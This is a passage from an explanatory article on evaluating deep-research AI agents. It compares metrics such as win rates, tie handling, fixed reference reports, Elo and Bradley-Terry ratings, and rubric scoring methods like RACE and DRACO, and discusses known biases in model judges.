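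The rule that turns a single bad criterion into a zero is harsh, and Asthana and colleagues also calculated the scores without it. OpenAI's agent still leads, by 61.5 to 57.2, so the rule accounts for about half of the original gap. Neither agent is clearly in first place, because OpenAI's lead over Google's agent isn't statistically significant and the margin of 26.3 tasks to 24.8 is also very small.

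The paper also has a stricter test, under which a response is good enough to accept if it averages at least 2.5 on the criteria and passes at least 80% of the checks. By that standard, o3 succeeded on 11 tasks and the other two on 9 each. A manager who needs a usable deliverable would see little difference between the three and would reject most responses from each.

### Which number for which question

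The win rate suits someone who would switch to a new agent only for a strictly better report. It groups ties with losses, so a 61% win rate could mean that the agent lost 7.6% of comparisons, as Google's agent did, or that it lost all the remaining 39%.

The non-tie win rate shows which report tends to win when the judge sees a difference, but it can be based on very few comparisons. A system with one win and 101 ties scores 1.0, the same as a system that won every time, so the tie rate should appear next to it.

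The half-credit win rate and the win margin measure the balance of wins over losses across all queries, but they don't measure how often the two reports differed. Doubao's agent wins about three and loses about three of every ten comparisons, yet its half-credit win rate of 50.1% is almost the same as the 50% for OpenAI's stored reports compared with themselves, which tie every time.

Of the published figures, only the average score reflects the size of a win or loss, so only it could have revealed the heavy losses behind Enterprise-DR's good win rate. But Enterprise-DR won more than half of its comparisons with OpenAI's agent and lost a quarter, while its average of 4.89 alone would suggest that the two were nearly always about equally good.

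Readers can calculate the counts from a table of win, tie and loss rates, and adding the average score gives them a rough idea of the margins. They need the score for each query to tell whether a few queries produced most of an agent's lead.

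## What does a tie mean, and how should it be counted?

Google's agent tied with the reference reports in 31% of its DeepConsult comparisons, while WebWeaver with Claude tied in 10%. That difference reversed their ranking between metrics. How those ties should count depends on how they arose. The two reports may be equally good, the judge may have failed to tell them apart, or the counting rule may have recorded a weak preference as a tie.

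### Where ties come from

A tie can arise in four ways. The judge may declare one, if the prompt allows it. The judge may pick a different winner when the order of the two reports is swapped, and the evaluator records the contradiction as a tie. Repeated trials may split evenly. Or the judge may score each report separately and give both the same number.

The judge calls two reports equal only when it declares a tie. A verdict that flips when the reports are shown in the opposite order is mostly evidence about the judge. *When LLM Judges Inflate Scores* (2026), a study of how models assess search results, counted such flips as ties and found tie rates from about 24% to over 45%, depending on the model. Stronger judges flip less often. Wu and colleagues had GPT-5.5 make 6,783 comparisons in both orders, and the winner reversed in 6.49% of them. In another 2.40%, the judge declared a tie in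 one order and named a winner in the other.

People and automatic evaluators also call ties on different pairs. The annotators in that study called seven of 80 pairs of reports ties, and the automatic evaluator picked a winner in all seven. Those pairs account for seven of its eleven disagreements with the annotators.

### What a four-of-six majority does to a weak preference

To see how You.com's four-of-six rule creates ties, assume that it applies to losses as well as wins, that the judge picks a winner in every trial, and that the trials are independent. If each trial favours the tested system with probability *p*, the chance that it wins exactly *k* of the six is

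C(6, *k*) × *p*^*k* × (1 − *p*)^(6 − *k*)

where C(6, *k*) is the number of ways to choose *k* trials out of six. A judge that flips a coin produces 64 equally likely sequences of votes. In 22 of them the tested system gets at least four votes, in 20 it gets exactly three, and in 22 it gets two or fewer. Such a judge therefore reports 34% wins, 31% ties and 34% losses without having read anything.

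| Preference per trial | Wins | Ties | Losses | Non-tie win rate | Half-credit win rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 34.4% | 31.3% | 34.4% | 0.50 | 50.0% |
| 60% | 54.4% | 27.6% | 17.9% | 0.75 | 68.3% |
| 70% | 74.4% | 18.5% | 7.0% | 0.91 | 83.7% |
| 80% | 90.1% | 8.2% | 1.7% | 0.98 | 94.2% |

A 60% preference becomes a non-tie win rate of 0.75. Majority voting is meant to make a small but steady preference easier to see, but it also makes the published number depend on the voting rule as well as the reports. If a win required five of six trials, the same 60% preference would give 23% wins, 73% ties and 4% losses. The win rate would fall by more than half, and the non-tie win rate would rise to 0.85.

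Position bias also raises the tie rate, even though swapping the order of the reports keeps it from favouring either agent. A judge that always picks the first report ties on every query. One that picks the first report 80% of the time, whatever the reports contain, ties on 42% of queries, which is more than a judge that flips a coin.

The calculation also gives a rough check on the launch result in *Benchmarking ARI*. If o3-mini had picked ARI with the same probability on every query, that probability would have to be about 71% per trial to produce 76% wins, and the rest would be 17% ties and 6% losses. The actual figures were 10% ties and 14% losses. So o3-mini's preference probably varied between queries, clearly favoring ARI on most and OpenAI's agent on some.

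### Equal scores that hide a preference

When a judge scores each text separately, many ties come from how it uses the scale. Landesberg (2026), in *When LLM Judge Scores Look Good but Best-of-N Decisions Fail*, studied best-of-N selection, in which a system generates several answers to one prompt and a judge picks the best. GPT-5 separately scored four chatbot answers to each of 5,000 Chatbot Arena prompts, on a scale from 0 to 100. These answers are far shorter than research reports.

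GPT-5 used only about 20 different scores, and it gave two answers to the same prompt equal scores in 66.5% of pairs. The reference scores that came with the data tied in 16.1% of pairs. When GPT-5 gave different scores, it agreed with the reference on which answer was better 67.6% of the time. Counting each tie as a coin toss lowered agreement to 55.2%.

Landesberg then showed GPT-5 both answers side by side for 7,000 pairs, still allowing ties. Ties dropped from 59.8% to 3.9%. In 3,662 of these pairs, the separate scores had tied although one answer had a higher reference score. When comparing the answers directly, GPT-5 picked a winner in 97.9% of these and was right in 78.5%. Its accuracy was 66.3% when the reference scores were close and 94.1% when they were far apart.

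In most of those ties, therefore, the same model could detect a difference that the tie did not record. "Right" here means agreement with a stored reference score, not with a new human verdict, and GPT-5 may not separate two 7,000-word reports as easily.

One remedy, from *TrustJudge* (2025), is to replace a 5-point scale with a finer one, such as 100 points, and to break ties in direct comparisons using the probabilities that the judge assigns to each verdict. The finer scale may not help much without the probabilities, because GPT-5 already had 101 scores available and did not use most of them.

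An evaluator can also choose how close two scores must be to count as a tie. Wu and colleagues had an AI system revise 40 reports to make each one better, worse or equally good, and human reviewers confirmed the results. Their full method, which includes direct comparisons, called a tie when the scores differed by no more than about 1.7 points out of 100. It correctly identified 26 of 39 equally good revisions and 32 of 40 improvements. A version that scored every report separately worked best with a threshold of 3.3 points, and correctly identified 29 of the 39 equally good revisions but only 6 of the 40 improvements. A method can identify most ties just by calling nearly everything a tie. Wu and colleagues tuned both thresholds on the same revisions, so either method would probably do somewhat worse on new ones.

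### Ties that a stricter prompt creates

Evaluators can also produce ties by trying to remove a bias. In *Debiasing as a Measurement Intervention*, Zhao, Wang and Chen (2026) built a benchmark, TraceJudgeBench, to study judges that favour an answer because it displays citations. They took 200 questions from HotpotQA, which require combining facts from several passages, and 200 from FinQA, which require calculations with financial data. For each question, they wrote two answers with the same content and added source titles, citation markers or blocks of quoted evidence to one.

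One question is whether Scott Derrickson and Ed Wood had the same nationality. Both answers are yes and give the same evidence, so the correct verdict is a tie, even though one answer repeats that evidence in a citation block.

Three commercial models judged each pair in both orders. With an ordinary prompt, GPT-5.5 chose the cited version in 85.8% of the HotpotQA comparisons, Claude Sonnet 4.6 in 50.9% and DeepSeek V4-Flash in 47.2%. GPT-5.5 never chose the plain version. Length doesn't explain its preference, because it picked the plain answer 99.5% of the time when the other had padding but no citations. Source titles alone won 58.8% of comparisons.

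A strict instruction to ignore such display succeeded on two tests. It raised the tie rate on these pairs to 100% for all three judges, and the judges still told right answers from wrong ones with at least 93% accuracy in the reported settings.

The problem appeared on 100 HotpotQA pairs with a moderate difference in quality. Both answers were correct, but the plain one gave the complete chain of evidence, while the cited one left out or weakened a step. For example, one question asks where the descendants of the Black Seminoles settled. Both answers name Coahuila in Mexico, but only the plain one explains how the people living there are connected to the Black Seminoles. Two annotators, working independently, both preferred the plain answer in 91 of the 100 pairs.

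Zhao and colleagues tried five prompts of increasing strictness and added two open-weight judges. L0 asks for the better answer overall. L1 warns against preferring an answer merely because it looks cited. L2 tells the judge to ignore citation formatting, length and polish unless they add substance. L3 puts correctness first and allows the completeness of the evidence as a tiebreaker. L4 requires a tie whenever both final answers are correct. This is how often each judge chose the better-supported answer; nearly all other verdicts were ties:

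| Judge | L0 | L1 | L2 | L3 | L4 | Two-call method |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 100.0% | 100.0% | 99.0% | 99.0% | 2.0% | 99.0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 100.0% | 97.5% | 91.0% | 71.5% | 11.0% | 100.0% |
| DeepSeek V4-Flash | 99.5% | 96.5% | 82.5% | 79.0% | 15.0% | 97.0% |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 99.5% | 97.5% | 89.5% | 90.0% | 25.5% | 98.5% |
| Gemma-3-12B | 100.0% | 99.5% | 97.0% | 43.0% | 52.0% | 96.5% |

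The collapse at L4 is not surprising, because the prompt tells the judge to ignore the very difference in question, and Zhao and colleagues treat it as a stress test. The L3 results are more worrying because that prompt explicitly lets the judge consider how complete the evidence is, yet Claude returned ties in 28.5% of comparisons and Gemma in 57%. On 50 similar pairs from FinQA, DeepSeek chose the better answer only 46% of the time at L3. GPT-5.5's results on the HotpotQA pairs barely changed until L4, so how much the judgments worsen depends on the judge as well as the prompt.

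Zhao and colleagues distinguish three kinds of tie. A tie between two answers with the same content is correct. A tie on a pair that people also find too close to call is a reasonable expression of uncertainty. Of the 100 pairs they tested where one answer was only slightly more specific, at least one annotator called a tie on 96, and the three commercial judges tied in at least 93% of comparisons at L2 and L3. A tie on a pair where people agree that one answer is better means the evaluation has missed a real difference. Claude at L3 tied in at least one order on 42 of the 100 moderate pairs, and people also saw a tie on only five of those.

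The remedy they tested uses two calls to the judge. The first call removes source titles and citation markers and reduces each answer to a fixed set of fields: the final answer, the supporting facts, the reasoning that links them, missing support, unsupported claims and remaining uncertainty. The second call compares the two sets of fields without access to the original answers. This restored nearly all the lost verdicts (last column of the table).

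The method costs five to six times as much as a single call, or about $19 to $22 per 1,000 comparisons with GPT-5.5. The first call may also largely decide the result, because a record that lists a missing step already shows which answer is weaker. The answers were short and built largely from templates. Readers want citations in a research report, so removing them before the comparison could remove a real advantage.

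### How evaluators count ties

Recent papers handle ties in different ways. *VeriTrace* includes a win rate that excludes ties, while *AgentDisCo* reports the separate rates, so readers can apply whichever rule for counting ties they prefer.

*Ground, Iterate, Trace* counts a tie as a win for neither side. It rounds scores to three decimals before comparing them, so that its own more precise measurements can't break ties with published results. On one biomedical task, a data leak made the answer easy to find, and five of seven entries got a perfect score. The researchers left that task out of the win rates because ties on it gave no information about the methods.

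In *When Agents Fail*, Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) count a tie as half a win. They compare programs that connect a language model to its tools, and give a program 1 point for a higher result than its rival's and 0.5 for an equal one. In *Before the Action*, Zhong, Jiang and colleagues (2026) use a finer scale to compare hypotheses written by language models. Their judge gives one of five verdicts, worth 1, 0.75, 0.5, 0.25 or 0, and they average the verdicts from both orders of presenting the hypotheses. An average of 0.5 can come from two ties or from a clear win in one order and a clear loss in the other, so they record separately whether the two orders agreed.

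### A model with a parameter for ties

Statisticians can also treat a tie as an outcome with its own probability. The Bradley-Terry model, a standard way to rank competitors from pairwise results, gives each system a strength but doesn't allow ties. In 1970 Roger Davidson added them with one extra parameter, ν (nu). Huang, Sun and Yang (2026), in *Prompt Perturbation for Reliable LLM Evaluation over Comparison Graphs*, apply his version to language models and describe half credit as a mere heuristic by comparison. For two systems with strengths π₁ and π₂, the probabilities are

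P(system 1 wins) = π₁ / *D*

P(system 2 wins) = π₂ / *D*

P(tie) = ν√(π₁π₂) / *D*

where *D* = π₁ + π₂ + ν√(π₁π₂). If ν is 0, ties never happen and the Bradley-Terry model returns. If ν is 1, two equally strong systems each win a third of the time and tie a third of the time. A system four times as strong as its opponent wins 57%, ties 29% and loses 14%.

The model describes each system's strength with one number, so it can't represent a cycle in which A beats B, B beats C and C beats A. Ties cause a similar problem when A ties with B and B ties with C, but A beats C. *Pair Difficulty Matters* (2026) cites earlier work in which ties accounted for 85–90% of such contradictions. Some of the contradictions involving ties may not be errors, because two differences too small to notice can add up to a noticeable one.

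It also assumes that ties are most common between equally strong systems and that the same ν applies to every pair. DeepConsult results don't fit these assumptions. The formulas imply that ν = *t*/√(*wl*), where *w*, *t* and *l* are the win, tie and loss rates. The figures from Li and colleagues give 1.44 for Google's agent and 0.27 for WebWeaver with Claude. With Google's ν, WebWeaver would have tied in 39% of its comparisons instead of 10%. Something other than strength must affect how often an agent's reports tie with OpenAI's.

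Davidson's model also assumes that the ratio of wins to losses equals the ratio of strengths, however many ties there are. Three wins and one loss therefore imply a strength ratio of 3 to 1, even if the two players also drew 96 times. *On Extending Direct Preference Optimization to Accommodate Ties* (2024) traces this assumption to Luce's choice axiom and notes that the Rao-Kupper model doesn't satisfy the axiom. *Tied Pools and Drawn Games* (2025) objects that draws between two players are evidence about how close they are in strength.

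For a table like DeepConsult's, where every system is compared only with the reference reports, how the model counts ties depends on whether the systems share one ν. If each system has its own ν, the strengths follow the ratio of wins to losses, so the ranking matches the one by non-tie win rate. If all systems share one ν, the standard fitting method (maximum likelihood) matches each system's expected wins plus half its expected ties to the observed total, so the ranking matches the one by half-credit win rate. WebWeaver with Claude ranks below the Qwen3-235B version in the first case and above it in the second.

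### When ties can be left out

The best argument for ignoring ties comes from human votes. In *Drawing Conclusions from Draws*, Tang, Zhang and colleagues (2025) analysed three sets of votes from Chatbot Arena and related sites, the largest with 106,000 votes. Ties made up 30–40% of each set. Rating systems borrowed from chess treat a tie as evidence of equal strength and move the two ratings closer together. When Tang and colleagues skipped those updates, predictions of later votes, including ties, improved by 0.5% to 3% in relative terms, depending on the rating system. Skipping the same number of updates at random didn't help.

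Ties seemed to depend mostly on the question. In a sample of 3,000 that GPT-4.1 rated for difficulty and objectivity, ties were 37% more likely on the easiest queries and 35% more likely on the most objective ones. The gap between the two models' own ratings made almost no difference. A tie on a question that nearly any model can answer is poor evidence that two models are equally capable.

This supports leaving ties out when the aim is to find the stronger system and the systems tie about equally often. It doesn't justify leaving them out for Google's agent and WebWeaver, because one tied three times as often as the other. Both answered questions from the same set, so easy questions can't readily explain the difference.

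Leaving ties out can also make an indecisive judge look reliable. In *When LLM Judges Inflate Scores*, Google's Gemma model chose the more relevant search result in 50.35% of pairs and the wrong one in 5.92%. In the rest, its answer changed when the order of the results changed, which counts as a tie. Without those ties, its accuracy is 89.47%. That figure is accurate for the pairs on which Gemma reached a verdict, but someone who needs a verdict on every pair would get a correct one only about half the time.

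Leaving out ties hides the most when the systems really are the same. Zhao and colleagues also had their judges compare two question-answering systems whose full answers differed only in how citations were displayed. With the ordinary prompt, DeepSeek preferred the cited version four times and the plain version once, and tied 395 times. The cited version's half-credit win rate is 50.4%, which correctly suggests no difference. Its non-tie win rate is 80%, based on only five of the 400 comparisons.

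## Is it fair to compare every system with one fixed report?

DeepConsult compares each ranked system's reports only with OpenAI's stored reports, not with those of the other ranked systems. With this fixed opponent, *n* systems need *n* sets of comparisons, while a round robin, which compares every system with every other, needs *n*(*n* − 1)/2. Both designs need three sets for three systems, but 15 systems need 15 sets with a fixed opponent and 105 in a round robin. One set takes 612 calls to the judge under You.com's launch procedure, so the totals for 15 systems are 9,180 and 64,260 calls. Adding a sixteenth system takes one more set with a fixed opponent and 15 more in a round robin.

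Using one fixed report also holds every system to the same standard. But systems can improve so much that comparing them with that report no longer separates them well, and a system's result against one report may not hold against others.

### A reference from spring 2025

OpenAI launched its agent in February 2025 and You.com published DeepConsult in May, so the reference reports date from between those months, though *Benchmarking ARI* doesn't give the exact dates. The agent in *VeriTrace*, a 2026 system running on an open model, beat those reports on completeness in 98.0% of comparisons, with 100 wins, one tie and one loss. Even a much better agent could raise that win rate by only two points.

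The non-tie win rate can reach its maximum even sooner. The GPT-5 version in *FS-Researcher* never lost on completeness, so it scored 1.000 even though it tied almost a quarter of its comparisons. Turning all of those ties into wins would not raise its score.

A fixed report becomes less useful for comparing systems once they beat it on almost every query. On completeness, WebWeaver failed to win on 15 of the 102 queries and the VeriTrace agent on two, so both won on at least 85. Those 85 queries contribute nothing to the difference between their win rates. The average scores (8.22 and 8.62) still use them, but they measure how far each report beat an old one. A judge could give two reports a 9 against the same weak report and still clearly prefer one of the two. Writing quality doesn't have this problem yet, since the VeriTrace agent's win rate there was only 62.8%.

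Replacing the old reports with the best ones available today would probably make the rankings less accurate. In *Mediocrity is the key for LLM as a Judge Anchor Selection*, Don-Yehiya, Yehudai and colleagues (2026) used each of 22 chatbots in turn as the fixed opponent on 750 prompts, mostly coding, maths and creative writing. They compared each resulting ranking with one from a full round robin with the same judge. With DeepSeek-V3 as judge, the closest match came from using Gemma 3 27B, a middling model, as the opponent, and the poorest from using o3, the strongest of the 22. The rank correlations were 0.957 and 0.818, which means that 5 of the 231 pairs of models were in the wrong order with Gemma as the opponent and 21 with o3.

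The reason is the same as on DeepConsult, except that here the systems often all lose instead of all winning. OpenAI's o3 beat all the other models on about 500 of the 750 prompts, and those prompts don't help rank the others. Very weak models also made poor opponents. The spread was wider when the rankings were compared with human votes. Using the best opponent misordered about 21% of pairs, and using o3 misordered about 34%. Don-Yehiya and colleagues found that the choice of opponent mattered about as much as the choice of judge.

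A good fixed opponent wins about half the time, but it becomes too weak as agents improve. In 2025, ByteDance's agent won about as often as it lost against OpenAI's reports. Compared with the agents of 2026, those same reports rank near the bottom, at least on completeness.

### When A beats B, B beats C and C beats A

Ranking by a fixed opponent also assumes that preferences are transitive: if A beats B and B beats C, then A beats C. A judge can break this rule without making any mistake. Suppose three agents rank as follows on three qualities, and the judge prefers whichever report is better on two of them:

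| Place | Depth | Coverage | Writing |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | A | B | C |
| Second | B | C | A |
| Third | C | A | B |

A beats B on depth and writing, B beats C on depth and coverage, and C beats A on coverage and writing. If A is the reference, C wins against it and B loses, so the table ranks C above B, although B beats C when the two are compared directly. Whichever agent we choose as the reference, the ranking of the other two contradicts their direct comparison.

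In *Investigating Non-Transitivity in LLM-as-a-Judge*, Xu, Ruis and colleagues (2025) looked for such cycles in AlpacaEval, a set of instructions for chatbots. They had two OpenAI models judge answers from 20 models, showing each pair in both orders. GPT-4-Turbo's preferences were non-transitive on about 4% of instructions when the three models being compared differed widely in strength, and on 8.5% when all three were close. For the weaker GPT-3.5-Turbo, the figure was 21–23% whether or not the models were close in strength. Tossing a coin for each pair would produce a cycle 25% of the time, since two of the eight possible outcomes are cycles. Position bias explains part of the non-transitivity, but GPT-4-Turbo also produced some cycles where its preferences were the same in both orders.

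Averaged over all instructions, no three models formed a cycle, but the win rates weren't fully consistent. GPT-4-Turbo and GPT-4o were level when compared directly, yet their win rates against Claude 3 Opus were 72% and 68%. Gaps this small are enough to change a ranking. When Xu and colleagues used each of the 20 models as the baseline in turn, only 20% of the models held the same position in all 20 rankings, and any two rankings agreed on 61% of positions on average. This measure is strict, because when one model climbs five places, five others drop by one, and all six count as having moved.

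To address this, Xu and colleagues ran a full round robin and ranked the models with the Bradley-Terry model. With a correction for answer length, the ranking's correlation (Kendall's) with human votes on Chatbot Arena was 86.3%, compared with 82.1% for AlpacaEval's fixed baseline. In a field of 20 models, that means 13 pairs in the wrong order instead of 17, a small improvement for roughly ten times as many comparisons. Xu and colleagues therefore also tested a tournament with fewer comparisons, which matches a new model with opponents near its estimated strength. It needs about five matches in a field of 20 and did nearly as well as the round robin.

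Cycles seem to be rarer with newer judges and research reports. Wu and colleagues found 34 cycles (0.3%) in 11,305 cases where GPT-5.5 compared three reports on one criterion. On a smaller set with the tied cases removed, the rate was 0.18% for GPT-5.5 and 1.18% for Gemini 2.5 Pro, the judge in *VeriTrace*. Judging one criterion at a time removes the kind of trade-off in the table above, so a single overall verdict might produce more cycles. *Can LLMs Rank?* (2026), summarizing other studies, describes cycles as common and worse with weaker judges. For DeepConsult, which also judges each dimension separately, the ceiling looks like a bigger problem than cycles.

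### From matches to ratings

The Bradley-Terry model gives each system a strength π, and the probability that A beats B is

P(A beats B) = π_A / (π_A + π_B)

Suppose A wins 20 of 30 matches against B, and B wins 20 of 30 against C. Strengths of 4 for A, 2 for B and 1 for C fit these results exactly. They also predict that A would beat C in 4/5, or 80%, of matches, even though the two have never been compared.

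Elo ratings, which come from chess, put the same strengths on a different scale. A rating is 400 × log₁₀ π plus a constant, which gives

P(A beats B) = 1 / (1 + 10^((R_B − R_A)/400))

A system with twice the strength of another is rated 120 points higher. A lead of 200 points means winning 76% of matches, and 400 points means 91%. Only the differences between ratings matter, so any constant can be added to all of them. Online chess sites update ratings after every game, so the ratings depend on the order of the games. Evaluators of language models usually fit all the matches at once instead, choosing the strengths that make the observed results most likely.

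Now let A and C play 30 matches, and let A win only 18. No set of strengths reproduces all three results, and the best fit is a compromise:

| Pair | Actual wins | Fitted probability |
|---|---|---|
| A against B | 66.7% | 59.1% |
| B against C | 66.7% | 59.1% |
| A against C | 60.0% | 67.6% |

A's lead over B has shrunk from 120 points to 64, although the two played no new matches. If C had instead won 20 of those 30 matches, every system would have 30 wins and the same rating, so the ratings would not show the cycle.

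The model doesn't help when every system is compared with a single opponent, because its only data are each system's results against the reference reports. For a system that never lost, such as the GPT-5 version on completeness, the best-fitting strength is infinite.

### How DR-Arena matches research agents

*DR-Arena* (Gao, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) compares research agents with each other in a tournament. The examiner, Gemini 3 Pro, picks a topic from Google Trends, collects linked web pages on it, and writes a question and a checklist of the facts that a correct answer must contain. In one example, the agents must identify a 1989 handheld console from a clue about its designer and compare its battery with those of its rivals. Two agents answer each question, and the examiner rates one "much better" or "better", or declares a tie.

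After a close verdict, the examiner asks another question, which is harder if both answers were good and easier if both were poor. If one agent won narrowly, the next question targets the loser's weakness. The match ends when one answer is judged "much better", one agent has a large enough lead in points, or the match reaches the maximum number of rounds. Gemini 2.5 Pro and o3, which are closely matched, needed 2.8 rounds on average.

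Gao and colleagues started with six agents and paired those with similar ratings, as in a Swiss chess tournament. Four rounds covered 12 of the 15 possible pairs, with 30 sets of web pages for each. DR-Arena's ranking matched that of Search Arena, where people vote on answers from search-enabled chatbots, except that fifth and sixth place were swapped (a rank correlation of 0.94). The match is less impressive than the correlation suggests, because only 17 points separated second place from sixth in the human ratings, so people preferred the second-placed agent to the sixth only about 52% of the time. In DR-Arena the same places were 133 points apart, which corresponds to a 68% preference for the second-placed agent.

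Deep Research Arena's *Leaderboard* extends the tournament to 15 agents and 1,303 matches. The agents' tie counts add up to 60, and each tie is counted for two agents, so 30 matches, or 2.3%, were ties. On DeepConsult, the VeriTrace agent tied 9.1% of its comparisons and Google's agent 31%. DR-Arena's low tie rate doesn't show that its judge is more decisive, because the follow-up questions are meant to break ties and the checklists give the examiner definite items to count. The tasks are also closer to hard fact-finding than to a consulting report, where two good answers can differ without either being wrong.

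Only 45 of the 105 possible pairs of agents were matched against each other, so the ratings have to account for which opponents each agent faced. DeepSeek V3.2 won 52.8% of its matches and has a rating of 945. Gemini 2.5 Pro won only 48.3% but has a rating of 1103, because it faced Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.4, o3 and GPT-5.1, while DeepSeek mostly faced agents from the lower half of the table. The ratings imply that Gemini would beat DeepSeek 71% of the time, but the two never met, so that estimate comes entirely from results against other agents.

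The table also contains a cycle. Claude Opus 4.6 won 66% of its matches against GPT-5.1, GPT-5.1 won 60% against o3, and o3 won 66% against Claude. With about 30 matches per pair, this could be luck, since a fair coin gives at least 60% heads in 30 tosses about 18% of the time.

### What a tournament costs

The extra judging is the easiest cost to reduce. Wu and colleagues replayed their results as if each of seven agents were joining the other six, and compared the newcomer with only some of them on each question:

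| Opponents per question | Judging tokens saved | Average error (points out of 100) | Correct rank |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 80% | 0.73 | 91% |
| 2 | 64% | 0.32 | 93% |
| 3 | 48% | 0.19 | 96% |

With two opponents, five of the seven agents were always ranked correctly. The other two had nearly equal scores and were ranked correctly only 74% and 78% of the time. Using fewer comparisons therefore causes the most errors when agents have similar scores and are hardest to rank.

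Ratings that depend on which agents take part are harder to deal with. Among DR-Arena's first six agents, GPT-5.1 led with 1084 points and o3 was third with 1041. On the larger leaderboard, o3 has 1160 and GPT-5.1 has 1135. GPT-5.1 still has the better record in their direct matches, but o3 won most of its matches against the newcomers Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, while GPT-5.1 lost most of its matches against them. Someone choosing between o3 and GPT-5.1 should probably trust their direct matches more than the ratings, though 30 matches is a small sample.

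Both of their ratings also rose, and Gemini 2.5 Pro's went from 1054 to 1103. The ratings average 1000 in both tables, so adding several weak agents raises the other agents' ratings even if those agents haven't improved. Elo ratings from different months therefore can't be compared unless something links the two scales. DeepConsult win rates can be compared across months if the judge and procedure stay the same, because OpenAI's stored reports never change.

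An evaluator can keep some of both advantages by storing every system's reports, entering the old ones in each new tournament, and fixing the rating of one stored set. For a small field, a full round robin is also practical. *VeriTrace* compared four agents with OpenAI's reports, which took four sets of comparisons. Comparing all four agents with each other would have taken six. Two of the agents beat OpenAI's reports equally often on comprehensiveness, and one set of direct comparisons between them would have shown which the judge preferred.

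## How are reports scored without declaring a winner?

Many benchmarks have the judge mark each report against written criteria and then combine the marks into a score, instead of asking which report is better. Benchmarks use such different criteria and formulas that a score of 60 would be outstanding on one and middling on another.

### RACE: points relative to a reference report

In DeepResearch Bench, Du and colleagues score reports with a method called RACE (Reference-based Adaptive Criteria-driven Evaluation). Before seeing any report, the judge model reads the task and proposes a weight for each of four dimensions. It does this several times, and the program averages the proposals. The prompt includes an example, a feasibility study of suburban charging stations for electric cars, with weights of 0.35 for insight (also called depth), 0.30 for comprehensiveness, 0.20 for instruction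 following and 0.15 for readability.

Next, the judge model writes specific criteria for each dimension, with weights that add up to 1. For a task on remote work and commercial property in US cities, one comprehensiveness criterion covers the effects on offices, shops and industrial space (weight 0.20), and another covers how the effects differ between cities (weight 0.15).

A model then strips all citations and reference lists from the report, because long or complicated citation formats can distort the scores. The judge reads the cleaned report alongside a reference report and scores both from 0 to 10 on every criterion. A score of 4 to 6 means the report basically meets the criterion, and 8 to 10 means it does so excellently. Du and colleagues took the reference reports from the April 2025 version of Google's Gemini agent.

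The rest is arithmetic. A report's score on a dimension is the weighted sum of its criterion scores, and its total is the weighted sum of its dimension scores. The final score is

RACE = tested report's total / (tested report's total + reference report's total)

and the published tables multiply it by 100. Here is an invented result for the charging-station task:

| Dimension | Weight | Tested report | Reference report |
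|---|---|---|---|
| Insight | 0.35 | 6.0 | 8.0 |
| Comprehensiveness | 0.30 | 7.0 | 8.0 |
| Instruction following | 0.20 | 8.0 | 8.5 |
| Readability | 0.15 | 7.0 | 8.0 |
| Weighted total | | 6.85 | 8.10 |

The tested report scores 6.85/14.95, or 45.8. Two reports with equal totals would give exactly 50.

Dividing by the sum of the two totals pushes scores toward the middle. If the reference report's total is 8, the possible results look like this:

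| Tested report's total | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| RACE score | 33.3 | 38.5 | 42.9 | 46.7 | 50.0 | 52.9 | 55.6 |

Everything from a weak report to a perfect one fits into 22 points. Readers can undo the compression by dividing a score by 100 minus that score, which gives the tested report's total as a share of the reference's. OpenAI's agent scored 46.98 in the original evaluation and Perplexity's scored 42.25. The gap looks small, but OpenAI's reports earned roughly 89% of the reference reports' points and Perplexity's roughly 73%. (The shares are approximate because the published scores are averages over 100 tasks.)

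Du and colleagues advise readers to look at rankings and proportional differences, and liken scores of 45 and 50 to human scores of 90 and 100. Their formula implies a bigger gap, because a report that scores 45 has earned 45/55, or 82%, of the reference's points.

No system reached 50 in the original evaluation. Google's agent came closest, with 48.88, which makes sense because it was compared with selected reports from the same product and month. The project page *deep research bench* shows that by April 2026 an agent from Grep.ai had scored 56.09 and ranked only second. Yan, Xu and colleagues (2026) report 58.03 for their agent, DuMate-DeepResearch. On a single task, a report can score 58 only if the judge gives the reference report about 7.2 or less, since the tested report can't get more than 10. The best agents are therefore approaching a maximum score that depends on how highly the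 judge rates a set of reports from 2025.

Sharma, Zhang and colleagues (2025) argue in *ResearchRubrics* that it is circular to rely on criteria and reference reports written by language models. In the original version of RACE, Gemini 2.5 Pro wrote the criteria, awarded the points and powered the agent that produced the reference reports.

### Three scores in the middle of the scale

A RACE score of 50, a DeepConsult score of 5 and an independent score of 5 out of 10 all sit at the midpoint, but they mean different things:

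| Score | What it means | What it doesn't establish |
|---|---|---|
| RACE, 50 | The report earned as many weighted points as Gemini's report from April 2025 | Whether both reports were good or both were poor |
| DeepConsult, 5 | On balance, the judge preferred neither this report nor OpenAI's stored one | Whether either report meets the needs of the task |
| Independent, 5 out of 10 | The report falls halfway up a scale that the prompt describes | Whether other agents do better or worse |

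Google's agent scored 48.88 on RACE, slightly below parity, and 6.70 in Li and colleagues' DeepConsult table, well above parity. These results are compatible because RACE compares the agent's reports with its own earlier ones, while DeepConsult compares them with OpenAI's.

When a judge scores reports without a reference report, a 5 can be a very poor result. *DeepResearchEval* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) used Gemini 2.5 Pro to score reports from nine commercial agents this way, and DeepSeek's agent came last with an average of 5.25.

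Even two scores for the same agent can look comparable when they aren't. DuMate-DeepResearch scores 58.03 on DeepResearch Bench and 61.95 on its successor, DeepResearch Bench II. The first score is a ratio that rarely gets far from 50. For the second benchmark, Du and colleagues list 9,430 yes-or-no criteria derived from articles by experts, so scores can go well above 62.

### Yes-or-no criteria with penalties

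In DRACO, Zhong and colleagues have the judge mark each criterion MET or UNMET, so it doesn't have to decide whether a passage deserves a 6 or a 7. About half of the criteria concern factual accuracy, 22% the breadth and depth of the analysis, 14% presentation and 12% citations. Each criterion has a weight. Of the 3,934 criteria, 415 describe faults, such as an unsupported claim, and have negative weights, so a report loses points when one of them is MET. Penalties typically range from 10 to 25 points outside medicine, but are 50 points for harmful clinical guidance and 500 for the most dangerous recommendations.

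The program adds up the weights of all the criteria marked MET and divides by the sum of the positive weights, which is the most a report could earn. It then limits the result to between 0 and 100%:

normalized score = max(0, min(1, sum of MET weights / sum of positive weights)) × 100%

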